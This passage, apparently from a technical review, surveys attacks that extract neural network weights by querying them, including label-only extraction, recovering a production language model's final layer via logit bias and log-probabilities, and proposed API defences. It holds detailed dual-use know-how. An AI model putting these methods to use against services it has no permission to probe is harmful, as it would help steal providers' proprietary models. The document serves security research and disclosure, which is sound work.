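The copy can be wrong on inputs that make a persistent neuron switch off or an inactive one switch on. If there are m such neurons and each leaves its usual state with probability at most ε, the copy is correct with probability at least 1 − mε. The disagreement is therefore largely about what counts as extraction. Recovering every neuron separately may take exponentially many queries, and is impossible if a neuron never switches. But an attacker doesn't have to do this if they accept a tiny share of wrong answers, as the usual definition of functional equivalence allows.

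The exponential trend comes from very deep, plain networks and randomly drawn inputs. A search aimed at a particular neuron might make that neuron switch much sooner. However, Ito and colleagues supplied exact bends in their tests. They describe both their own attack and the one they criticise as "entirely theoretical" because numerical errors build up with depth.

### Faster grouping and better signs

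By 2026 the attack worked in theory but was still impractical, because grouping the bends took too long and the signs were unreliable in deeper layers. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) worked on the grouping in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*. Carlini and colleagues' test compares about 2d directions for each pair of bends, where d is the number of inputs to the layer. The algebraic attack needs only four, the normals on either side of each bend. At any bend, some combination of the two normals gives the weight vector of the neuron that switches there. If both bends belong to the same neuron, both pairs of normals can be combined to give the same vector, so the four normals span only three dimensions.

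An even faster test estimates the neuron's weight vector directly from the normals at each bend. Two bends probably belong to the same neuron if their estimates are nearly parallel, which takes one short calculation to check. Grouping 2,000 bends this way took about a minute, compared with 847 hours for the older test.

Chen and colleagues then tried to recover signatures from a digit classifier with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons, using only labels. The first layer took about three minutes and 2^24.3 queries, and the second took 4.2 hours and 2^30.8 queries. In the third layer, they recovered 26 of the 64 neurons after 6.6 hours and 2^32.2 queries. The recovered parameters had errors of at most 2⁻³⁶, but the researchers did not extract the complete network.

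They also tested their grouping on the architecture with 3,072 inputs that Carlini and colleagues had used. They recovered the first layer in 6.4 hours and 238 of the second layer's 256 neurons in 4.2 hours. For the first layer alone, they estimated that the older test would have taken about 826,000 hours, or 94 years, to group 100,000 bends. They extrapolated from a sample of 200 bends, and a large cluster could divide the work, but the estimate suggests that "weeks" was optimistic. In this experiment too, the program read the normals from the network's weights. The reported 2^22.8 queries are only about 70 per bend, far fewer than an attacker would need to measure each normal across 3,072 inputs.

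The signs turned out to be harder to recover than the 2024 results suggested. In *Normal Alignment*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that measuring distances works only slightly better than guessing in deeper layers, and sometimes gives the wrong sign with high confidence. Measuring distances would leave the attacker with 2⁵² combinations of signs to try on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons, and 2⁸² on a digit network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons and one of 32. Their statistical method recovered all the signs of both networks in polynomial time.

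Ito, Miura and Todo found another way to tell on which side a neuron is active, without extra queries. An active neuron adds a multiple of its own weights to the boundary's normal, so the normal usually points more closely along those weights or directly away from them. In the three-neuron example, the neuron's weights are (3, −1). On one side, the normal is (1, 2) at both bends, and the cosine of the angle between it and the weights is 0.14. On the other side, the normals are (5, −4) and (1, 0), with cosines of 0.94 and 0.95, so the neuron is active on that side, where 3x₁ − x₂ is positive.

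In a large network the contrast is much weaker, because many other neurons contribute to each normal. The attacker corrects for the directions that the other neurons' weights favour and combines the evidence from about 50 bends. On a digit network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, this gave the correct sign for 506 of the 510 neurons tested in layers two to five. The older method, which measures distances, gave 337 correct signs from the same 50 bends, including only 67 out of 126 in the fifth layer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, because its designers recommend up to 1,000 bends per neuron. Both methods were also given exact bends and exact weights for the earlier layers.

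### Complete extraction from labels

Ito, Miura and Todo used their sign recovery in what they describe as the first complete black-box extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone. The attacker knew the architecture and could submit any real numbers as inputs. The target networks recognised digits or clothing. Each had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 16 neurons, ten outputs and about 14,000 parameters.

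| Hidden layers | Trained on | Bends collected | Queries | Same label as the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Digits | 20,000 | 2^32.31 | 98.48% |
| 4 | Clothing | 20,000 | 2^32.30 | 100.00% |
| 6 | Digits | 400,000 | 2^36.62 | 99.95% |
| 6 | Clothing | 400,000 | 2^36.62 | 99.74% |

Fast grouping and correct signs were not enough on their own, because in deeper layers random inputs produce only a few different patterns of active neurons, which misleads the test for grouping bends. For example, if several bends lie on one piece of the decision boundary, the attacker may mistake that piece for a neuron. Bends from a later layer can also appear to belong to the current one. The attacker can detect many of these false neurons by checking whether the boundary bends at other places where the supposed neuron should switch.

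Some weights stay unknown because the neuron that feeds into them is almost always inactive at the bends the attacker has collected. To find them, the program searches for a better bend or uses cross-layer extraction on the next layer. Finally, it checks the signs against all the normals and reverses a sign when that removes contradictions.

The attack recovered every neuron except those that were active for at most 1% of random inputs. The largest error in the normalised weight vectors was about 9 × 10⁻⁶. No persistent neurons appeared, so these runs did not test the case behind the dispute over polynomial time.

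The agreement rates come from 100,000 inputs of random noise, so they do not measure how often the copy would agree with the original on real digits. A neuron that noise almost never activates may well respond to a particular handwritten shape. The networks are also tiny by commercial standards. Still, the result shows that hiding the scores does not make it impossible to recover a deep network's weights. Other researchers, including Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) in *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, have extended label-only attacks to convolutional networks.

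### What the attacker and the customer pay

Hiding the scores makes the attack require far more queries. For a network with 784 inputs, these experiments used an average of about 265,000 queries per bend, roughly 85 times the 3,100 or so needed to measure one critical point with raw outputs. Most of the difference arises because the attacker must find each boundary position by binary search, whereas a raw output would give the slope almost at once.

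A cryptographer would not consider a factor of 85 a strong defence, because it does not grow with the number of neurons. Depth may matter more. Ito, Miura and Todo collected 20 times as many bends when they went from four hidden layers to six. They did not establish how few would have been enough, so results from two depths are too little evidence to tell whether the work required grows exponentially.

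The defence already looks strong, given the money and time an attack would take. Extracting each of the smaller networks took about 5.3 billion queries, and each of the larger ones about 106 billion. At Google's 2016 price of $0.50 per thousand queries, that would cost about $2.7 million and $53 million, even though a student could train these networks on a laptop. An attacker with 100 accounts, each allowed 100,000 queries a day, would need nearly 18 months for a smaller network and 29 years for a larger one. The queries would also be conspicuous because they form dense clusters along the boundary between two classes. However, nobody appears to have tested a query monitor against this attack.

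These attacks also need very precise inputs. An attacker who can submit any real number can keep halving an interval until they locate the boundary to ten or more decimal places. If a service accepts only whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, the attacker cannot try values in between. Returning only labels and accepting only ordinary images might therefore work much better together than either alone, but the complete extractions assumed unrestricted inputs, so they do not show whether this is true.

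Returning only labels gives much less protection against an attacker who just wants a network that does the same job. In Dziedzic and colleagues' experiments, for example, the MixMatch attacker received only labels and still made the most accurate copy. The copy that a cryptanalytic attacker computes from labels does have one defect. The scale of its scores is arbitrary, so its probabilities can be wrong. In a two-class network, a raw output of 0.2 means a probability of 55%, while an output of 2 means 88%. But the scale is a single unknown number, and an attacker with some labelled examples could estimate it.

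Honest customers lose the scores as well. A clinic might want a doctor to look at every scan with more than a 5% chance of showing a tumour, but the model returns "healthy" whether that chance is 0.1% or 49%. Without scores, a customer also can't rank results, send doubtful cases to a person, or choose a stricter threshold than the provider's. Rounding the scores would preserve more of this information. A provider could instead give full scores only to vetted customers, but any of them could then mount the easier attack that scores allow.

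## Changes to language-model interfaces after the 2024 attack

Earlier extraction attacks had targeted small research networks. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered weights from OpenAI's commercial language models. They obtained only the final layer, but OpenAI and Google both restricted their services as a result.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, just as a classifier gives one to every class. The differential attack doesn't work on language models because an attacker can't change a token by a tiny amount, and because these models contain many components besides ReLU layers. Carlini and colleagues therefore started from the output and worked backwards.

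### The algebra of the final layer

Just before it produces its logits, the model condenses the text into a hidden vector g, a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. The final layer multiplies g by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so the logits are z = W · g. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width, which makes W a tall matrix. Mistral-7B, a model with public weights, has 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so its W contains about 131 million weights, just under 2% of the model.

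Suppose a model has five tokens and a width of two, and the attacker sends three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Logit for prompt 1, g = (2, 1) | Logit for prompt 2, g = (1, 3) | Logit for prompt 3, g = (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| E | (−1, 2) | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The attacker sees only the logits. In every row, the third logit is twice the first minus the second. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns, because every column is a combination of the two columns of W. The attacker concludes that the width is two.

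With thousands of prompts, the attacker uses a singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of numbers into independent patterns and gives the size of each. For the three columns above, the sizes (the singular values) are about 8.9, 6.7 and 0. In a real model, rounding errors make the zeros slightly positive, so the attacker looks for the largest relative drop from one value to the next. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 values. The method also came within one of the true width for four of the five other open models that Carlini and colleagues tried. For the fifth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because 11 of the model's directions carry almost no signal.

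The same logits reveal the final layer's matrix W up to an unknown linear transformation. The first two columns form a matrix with rows (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 4), (1, −2) and (0, 5). This matrix equals W · G, where G is the 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the hidden vectors (2, 1) and (1, 3). If the rest of the model produced G⁻¹ · g instead of g, this matrix would give the same logits. No query can distinguish the two versions, so the attacker cannot recover W itself. The singular value decomposition also gives W multiplied by an unknown matrix, but more accurately, because it uses all the prompts.

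### Obtaining the logits from a commercial service

No provider returned the full list of logits, but OpenAI's service returned the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the five most likely tokens. It also accepted a logit bias, a number between −100 and 100 that the customer could add to the logits of chosen tokens. Developers use logit bias to ban words or to restrict a model to a fixed set of answers.

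In the example's first prompt, C has the highest logit, 3. The attacker adds a bias of 10 to token E, which raises its logit from 0 to 10 and puts it at the top. The log-probabilities of E and C then differ by 7. Subtracting the bias gives −3, so E's true logit is 3 below C's. With five log-probabilities per answer, the attacker can compare four tokens with the original top token in each query. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries per prompt, and the attacker needs at least as many prompts as the model's width, h. Finding the width alone takes far fewer queries, because the attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than h tokens.

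Tighter limits on the two features would not have been enough. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could still estimate the logits if the service returned only the top token's log-probability and allowed no bias except −1. Lowering an unlikely token's logit by 1 makes the top token slightly more probable, and the size of the increase reveals that token's original probability. This version recovered about 6 bits of each logit, compared with 23 bits for the main attack.

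### What the attackers recovered

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to attack five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimated) |

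OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage. After allowing for the unknown transformation, the typical error per weight was below 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for randomly chosen weights on open models. The paper describes Google's PaLM-2 as vulnerable but reports no extraction from it.

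The attack relies on the model's final step being linear, so extracting the transformer blocks underneath would take a different kind of attack. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, but its width gives competitors a rough idea of the model's total size, which OpenAI had kept secret.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024 and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. OpenAI has not published the model's width, but they guessed that it was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would make the width look larger. They estimated from open models of that width that gpt-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion parameters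 for each token.

Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers need not close the gap. The set of possible outputs is different for every model, and even a little further training changes it, so a customer who knows this set can check whether a provider has quietly replaced or updated a model. They argued that this benefit outweighed the harm, since knowing the model's width does not help a competitor build a better one.

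### The proposed defences

Carlini and colleagues listed eight ways to stop or hinder the attack.

| Defence | What it blocks | What it costs users | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Every known way of obtaining all the logits | They can no longer steer or constrain the output this way | Follows from how the attack works |
| Offer only a list of banned tokens | The use of bias to promote unlikely tokens | They can ban words but not favour them | Not tested |
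| Forbid logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query | The cheapest attacks | They must choose one or the other | Attack costs about ten times as much |
| Limit logit-bias queries per prompt | Learning enough logits for any one prompt | Heavy users meet the limit, and the provider must track queries across accounts | Not tested |
| Detect suspicious queries | Recognisable attack patterns | False alarms | Not tested |
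| Add noise to the logits | Precise measurement | Less accurate outputs | Small tests on GPT-2, ada and babbage |
| Add a wider, nonlinear layer before the output | The low-dimensional structure itself | Slower, more expensive answers | Not tested |
| Make the final layer look wider | Learning the true width | Little, if the added signal is weak | Tested on GPT-2 Small |

An interface that lets customers ban tokens needs to strictly limit how many they can ban per query. Otherwise, an attacker could ban the most likely tokens, read the log-probabilities of the next few, ban those too, and repeat this until they had covered the whole vocabulary. OpenAI let customers bias at most 300 tokens per query. With a similar limit on bans, the attacker could recover far fewer than the thousands of logits needed for each prompt.

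The nonlinear layer would remove the weakness, but it would have to be wider than the vocabulary. For 32,000 tokens, the last matrix alone would need more than a billion weights, compared with 131 million in Mistral-7B. Finlayson and colleagues pointed to designs that avoid the problem, but a provider would have to train a new model to use one.

The owner can make a model appear wider by adding columns to its output matrix W and feeding them random numbers alongside the real hidden vector. In a test by Carlini and colleagues, GPT-2 Small appeared to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768. They did not try an attack designed for this defence. If the random numbers are fresh for every query, an attacker can repeat each query and average the answers, which shrinks the false signal but not the real one.

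Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, found that averaging about 40 answers was enough to defeat independent noise on the logits. They therefore computed the noise from the hidden vector with a secret key, so that the same prompt always receives the same noise. They also tried to break their own schemes on Mistral-7B. Sorting the noise to match the order of the logits preserved the ranking of tokens, but the sorted noise revealed the model's width. Another scheme passed the logits through the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), then added the same constant to a random quarter or half of them. The researchers undid these steps and estimated the width at about 3,600, close to the true 4,096.

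Softplus with normally distributed noise withstood all its designers' attacks. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 57.8% to 56.6%, because the most probable tokens mostly kept their order. But on average, half of the total probability moved to different tokens, so the scheme would mislead a customer who relied on log-probabilities. Those attacks are the only evidence that the scheme is secure, and they measured whether the model's width stayed hidden. An attacker might still be able to estimate much of the final layer from the noisy logits.

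### What OpenAI and Google changed

The blog post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which has the same title as the paper, describes the disclosure. The researchers built a working attack in November 2023 and notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its service after the usual 90-day waiting period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited customers' ability to use logit bias and log-probabilities together. At OpenAI, a bias could still change which token the model chose, but it no longer affected the log-probabilities in the answer. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

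OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped customers from requesting log-probabilities for the tokens of their own prompts. With that feature, the attack would have needed fewer queries, because one query could have covered many prompts.

Separating the two features preserves most of their ordinary uses, since a developer can still ban a word in one query and read the model's confidence in another. But the researchers acknowledged that the change only makes the attack more expensive.

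### What the restricted interfaces still reveal

An attacker can measure the gap between two tokens' logits without log-probabilities by raising the lower token's bias until the model outputs it. In the example, token E overtakes C when its bias passes 3, so its logit is 3 below C's. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) had already described this search, which treats the model's output token as a hard label. Carlini and colleagues made it faster by adjusting many tokens' biases at once.

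| Interface | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Logit bias with five log-probabilities | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Logit bias only, one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Logit bias only, many tokens at once | 3.7 | 18.0 |

The best method without log-probabilities needed about 15 times as many queries as the original attack. At that ratio, the estimated cost of extracting gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's final layer would rise from $2,000 to about $30,000, which a competitor could afford. Carlini and colleagues also calculated that no attack on this interface could be much more than twice as efficient as theirs, assuming the logits are spread evenly over a known range.

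OpenAI's restriction left part of the original weakness in place. According to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), the company's interface still offered logit bias and the top token's log-probability. An attacker could use repeated queries to find the gap between any token and the top token, and then calculate that token's log-probability.

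These methods measure only differences between logits, so in exact arithmetic they cannot recover the logits' common level. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that rounding reveals it. A computer rounds the sum of a logit and a bias, and the rounding becomes coarser as the numbers get larger. With a suitable bias, rounding can therefore change which token has the highest logit, depending on the common level.

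Chen and Gong ran open models with up to 4 billion parameters on their own servers and observed only the chosen tokens. For Qwen3-0.6B, they recovered exact logits on all 128 test inputs in each of three widely used serving programs, using about 119 queries per input on average. They also extracted the complete final layer of a tiny model with 512 tokens and a width of 64, again up to a linear transformation. This took 96 prompts and about 1.4 million token choices.

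One proposed remedy subtracts the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias. In its proposers' tests, this closed the new leak by hiding the logits' common level, and it did not change which tokens the model chose. It does not hide the differences between logits, which are more useful to an attacker and are enough to build a final layer that gives the same probabilities.

A service can also leak its model's final layer without offering logit bias, if it shows enough of the model's token ranking. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) examined interfaces that list tokens from most to least likely without giving probabilities. On open models, full rankings were enough to recover the final layer approximately. Showing only a sufficiently short list of top tokens prevented this.

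The same paper proposes using token rankings to identify a model. A final layer can produce only a tiny share of all possible orderings, and finding another layer that produces the same set is NP-hard. A provider could let customers verify which model they are using without revealing its weights. But the list would have to be long, since distinguishing Olmo 3 8B, an open model, from a further-trained version of itself required the top 2,481 tokens of the one ranking tested.

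### What customers can see in 2026

According to the 2026 paper on rankings, access to token probabilities is increasingly rare. OpenAI and Google still offer it in some cases. OpenAI's reference page *Create a model response*, which covers GPT-5.6 and later models, lists log-probabilities as an optional output. Their availability depends on the model and its settings. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, customers reported getting log-probabilities for the chosen token from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 with reasoning switched off. Requests for two or more alternatives often failed with a server error. According to an error message one user quoted, reasoning models do not support log-probabilities at all.

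*openai chat completions*, an unofficial reference, states that OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 reject both log-probabilities and logit bias. The forum tests contradict it on log-probabilities, so it is weak evidence about logit bias too. If the reference is right about logit bias, attacks that depend on promoting unlikely tokens cannot work on those models.

Google has both restricted and expanded access to log-probabilities. One customer reported in *Get logprobs at output token level* that a daily limit blocked further requests for log-probabilities from Gemini 1.5 Flash after three calls. But in July 2025 Google officially introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, explained that customers could request between 1 and 20 alternatives for each token, and recommended using the feature to send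 doubtful classifications to a person. Another customer later reported in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that a newer Google interface had no such setting.

An interface that returns 20 log-probabilities and does not accept logit bias should reveal little about the final layer. Each new prompt gives the attacker at most 20 numbers but adds a hidden vector with perhaps thousands of unknown entries, so the unknowns increase faster than the equations. Real hidden vectors may follow patterns that an attacker could exploit, so this argument does not prove the interface secure. In 2024, however, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method for recovering full outputs without logit bias.

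Such an interface does reveal smaller details. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used a single query to tell whether a model stored its logits in 32, 16 or 8 bits. To turn the log-probabilities back into logits, they searched for a constant that, when added to all 20, gave values that a particular computer format can represent exactly. They found that GPT-4 used a 32-bit format, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one.

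## Network designs that earlier attacks could not handle, 2025 and 2026

An owner who leaves the interface unrestricted may still hope that the network is safe because no published attack covers its design. In slides about their 2020 attack, Carlini and colleagues said that query access is enough to extract a network's hidden parameters, but a footnote limited this claim to small, fully connected ReLU networks with a few layers, computed in 64-bit precision. Most commercial networks violate several of these conditions. During 2025 and 2026, researchers extended the attack to more networks, usually by removing one condition and keeping the rest.

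### Depth

The 2020 method rarely worked beyond the third hidden layer. Liu and colleagues, who published a fix at EUROCRYPT 2026, found that it failed mainly because it had too few independent equations.

In a deep network, every change that the attacker makes to the input must first pass through the earlier layers. Suppose that at some critical point three neurons are active in the second layer but only two in the first. The three second-layer outputs then cannot change independently. If two of them change by a and b, the other might always change by a + b. A third-layer neuron with weights (1, 2, 3) responds with

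a + 2b + 3(a + b) = 4a + 5b,

but a neuron with weights (4, 5, 0) would respond in the same way. The 2020 program can return any of the possible answers.

At another critical point of the same neuron, different first-layer neurons may be active, so the last of the three outputs changes by a − b. The neuron's response there is 4a − b, and only the weights (1, 2, 3) fit both measurements. Liu and colleagues combine critical points in pairs like this. They accept a match only if there are more equations than unknowns, which makes an accidental match very unlikely. In a digit network with eight neurons per layer, this let them use at least 90% of a layer's critical points, up from about 6% in the fourth layer.

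The improved program also removes false neurons. Critical points from a deeper layer can match one another if the same neurons are active in between, and the attacker then mistakes them for a neuron of the current layer. The program follows each candidate's hyperplane and rejects the candidate if the hyperplane bends at a neuron that the attacker has not yet recovered. To find the signs, it combines the neuron wiggle with the older system of equations. The wiggle alone got every sign right in two of the seven layers tested, while the combination did so in all seven.

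Liu and colleagues extracted two networks, each with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, using raw 64-bit outputs and knowledge of the architecture. Extraction took 1 hour 47 minutes and nearly 300 million queries for a digit network, and about 19.5 hours and 930 million queries for a network for small colour photographs. They recovered over 99.6% of the weights that can affect each network's output, but this figure overstates the result because about 93% of the digit network's weights are in its first layer, which is the easiest to extract. For about a quarter of random inputs, the output depended on at least one weight they had not recovered. For the rest, the relative error in the output was at most 0.00003 for the digit network and 0.0004 for the photograph network.

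This method cannot recover some of the missing weights, however many queries the attacker sends, because every critical point of the neuron lies where the neuron feeding it is inactive. Both neurons are active elsewhere, so such a weight still affects some of the network's answers, and a different method might recover it. The complete attack failed for another reason on a digit network with 16 neurons per layer. By the seventh layer, rounding errors had built up so much that the program found only 12 of the 16 signatures, too imprecisely to continue.

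### Layers wider than their input

A similar shortage of equations protects some shallow networks. In their 2025 paper on PReLU networks, Chen and colleagues ran the 2020 program on a 10-30-30-1 network, and it failed. About 15 of the 30 first-layer neurons are active at a typical input, so the attacker has to solve for about 15 weights of each second-layer neuron at that input. But the attacker can change the input in only 10 independent directions, which gives 10 equations. The 10-20-20-1 network that Carlini and colleagues extracted in 2020 was just narrow enough, with about 10 active neurons and 10 inputs.

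Chen and colleagues knew of no effective way around this limit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found one within a year and described it in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2026). Their attack uses projection to combine measurements from several points. They tested it on eight networks with widening layers and eight others for CIFAR-10 photographs. They also improved the neuron wiggle by choosing a better direction for each step. The new version found every sign in their tests with 30% to 74% fewer queries.

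### Activations that let negative values through

The PReLU is a ReLU variant that multiplies negative values by a slope s instead of replacing them with zero. Each neuron has its own learned slope, usually between 0 and 1. The output still bends sharply at critical points, so the attacker can find signatures much as before. The signs are harder to find, because the older methods rely on an inactive neuron having no effect on the output. When s is close to 1, the output behaves almost the same way on both sides of a critical point.

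Chen and colleagues measured the effect on a 784-210-210-1 network that distinguished nines from twos. The network had about 209,000 weights, and all its slopes were above 0.9. The neuron wiggle gave the wrong sign for 29 neurons in the first layer and 48 in the second, and using 4,000 critical points per neuron instead of 200 didn't help. Trying every combination of the doubtful signs would take exponential time.

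Chen and colleagues solved this by measuring how strongly a neuron affects the output on each side. Suppose the neuron 3x₁ − x₂ from the worked example has a negative-side slope s of 0.25 and an outgoing weight of 2. Raising its value by 1 changes the output by 2 on the positive side and by 0.5 on the negative side. Since s is less than 1, the weaker side must be the negative one, and the ratio 0.5 / 2 gives the slope. A more precise version treats the slope as a weight that the attacker can refine along with the others. It found all 420 signs in the 784-210-210-1 network, given correct weights for the earlier layers. The team also ran complete attacks on various PReLU networks trained on random data or handwritten digits, and showed that an attacker can use the top few probability scores instead of raw outputs.

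Leaky ReLU uses one fixed slope for all neurons, and it may help an attacker. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) recovered 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial network when it used Leaky ReLU, and none when it used ReLU. The advantage did not hold for every layer and architecture. Their program also read gradients, hidden values and true weights, which no customer can see. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions*, Qi, Lei and colleagues (2026) extended extraction to several more activation functions, including when the attacker sees only the output labels.

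### Smooth activations, step by step

Many language models use smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). These have no sharp bends and so no critical points. In 2023, Canales-Martínez and colleagues wrote that their attack could not extend to such functions.

The SiLU activation function is almost exactly linear far from zero. At z = 60 it differs from z by about 5 × 10⁻²⁵, and at z = −60 it differs from zero by the same amount. These differences are far too small to show in a 64-bit output. The network therefore has large linear zones separated by narrow curved strips. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) compare neighbouring linear zones and use higher-order derivatives, which measure how the slope changes. Their attack covers GELU, SiLU, SELU, the sigmoid and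 others.

The two-neuron network shows why such measurements can reveal the weights. With SiLU in place of the ReLU, it becomes

f(x₁, x₂) = 2 · SiLU(3x₁ − x₂) − SiLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 1).

At (120, 300), the neurons' values are 60 and 721, so both are in their linear range, and the gradient is (5, −4). At (80, 300), the values are −60 and 681, and the gradient is (−1, −2). Subtracting the second gradient from the first gives (6, −2), the same multiple of the first neuron's weights that the attacker would measure with a ReLU. The formulas for the two zones are 5x₁ − 4x₂ − 1 and −x₁ − 2x₂ − 1. They are equal where 6x₁ − 2x₂ = 0, which is the centre of the strip, so the first neuron's bias is zero.

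With a ReLU, the attacker would not need the size of the weights, because a larger incoming weight and a smaller outgoing one cancel out. With SiLU they do not cancel, since larger incoming weights make the strip narrower. The attacker can find the size from the curve inside the strip. Near zero,

SiLU(z) = z/2 + z²/4 − z⁴/48 + …

At (100, 300), the first neuron's value is 0, and the second neuron is still in its linear range. Let a be the first neuron's unknown weight for x₁ and v its outgoing weight. Along the x₁ direction, the second derivative of the output is va²/2 and the fourth is −va⁴/2. The fourth divided by the second is −a². The attacker measures 9 and −81, so a² = 9 and the weight has size 3. Then v = 2 · 9 / 9 = 2. Along x₂, the derivatives are 1 and −1, so the first neuron's weight for x₂ has size 1.

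The neuron's sign still has to be determined. Because SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z, a reversed neuron has the same curve as the original, apart from a linear term. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) discusses the sign ambiguity that this symmetry causes. In the small network, the sign can be determined from the zones. If the neuron were −3x₁ + x₂, it would be active at (80, 300) and contribute (−6, 2) to the gradient there. The second neuron would have to supply the remaining (5, −4), but it can only supply multiples of its weights, (1, 2). In a larger network, other neurons may be able to absorb the linear term, which makes the sign harder to determine.

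Asselineau and colleagues showed that an attacker who does not know the activation function can also identify it, because the functions approach their linear zones at different rates. At z = 6, for example, SiLU differs from z by about 0.015, and GELU by only 6 × 10⁻⁹.

The attacker needs very precise outputs to estimate the derivatives. To estimate the fourth derivative with steps of 0.01, the attacker divides a combination of five outputs by 0.01⁴, which magnifies any rounding error a hundred million times. The output at (100, 300) is −701. Neighbouring 64-bit numbers of that size are about 10⁻¹³ apart, so the estimate of the fourth derivative, whose true value is −81, is off by roughly 10⁻⁵. In 32-bit arithmetic the gap is 0.00006, and the error is in the thousands. Longer steps magnify rounding errors less but capture less of the curve's detail. In 16-bit arithmetic the gap is 0.5, about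 as large as the greatest difference between the SiLU curve and a sharp ReLU bend here, so rounding hides almost all of the curve. The attacker could still compare the linear zones by taking long steps.

Zhang and colleagues list this need for precision as a weakness of the attack, and add that the attack may recover only some of the parameters. However, Asselineau and colleagues found that signatures are easier to recover with several smooth activations than with a ReLU. An owner may choose GELU for its accuracy, but it is not a reliable defence.

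### A leak from private computation

Zhang and colleagues found that one way of protecting customers' privacy can expose the model owner's weights. In privacy-preserving machine learning, a provider computes predictions without seeing the customer's input. Many such systems store numbers as integers and treat a fixed number of the binary digits as the fractional part. A result too large for the format wraps around without an error, like a car's odometer returning to zero.

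For example, a 16-bit format with eight bits after the point covers the range from −128 to just under 128, so 128.1 becomes −127.9. If the neuron x₁ + 2x₂ + 1 uses this format, its value jumps along the line x₁ + 2x₂ + 1 = 128, which is parallel to the line where a ReLU would switch. An attacker who locates points on that line learns the direction of the neuron's weights, even if its activation is smooth. The jump is also large, so the attacker needs far less precision to detect it.

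Zhang and colleagues used this leak to recover all the parameters of networks with widening layers and smooth, unbounded activations. Rejecting values that are about to overflow would probably close the leak, but checking hidden values in a private computation takes extra work. The result does not apply to ordinary services that compute in floating point, where large values do not wrap around.

### Convolutions, pooling and unknown architecture

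Researchers disagreed at first about whether the attack worked on convolutional networks. Canales-Martínez and colleagues said that it applied without modification, because a convolutional layer is a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat. But *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2024) stated that existing attacks could target only fully connected networks. Its attack used physical measurements of a microcontroller to split the network into linear parts.

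The main obstacle to a pure query attack was max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. The output then bends where two neurons tie for the largest value, as well as where a neuron reaches zero. Take a filter with weights (2, 5) that slides along three pixels. It forms the neurons 2x₁ + 5x₂ and 2x₂ + 5x₃. Where they tie, the jump in the gradient is a multiple of

(2, 5, 0) − (0, 2, 5) = (2, 3, −5).

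The 2020 program would wrongly record this as a neuron. An attacker who recognises the tie can use it to find the ratio of the filter weights k₁ and k₂. The difference must have the form (k₁, k₂ − k₁, −k₂), so the measurement gives a ratio of 2:5.

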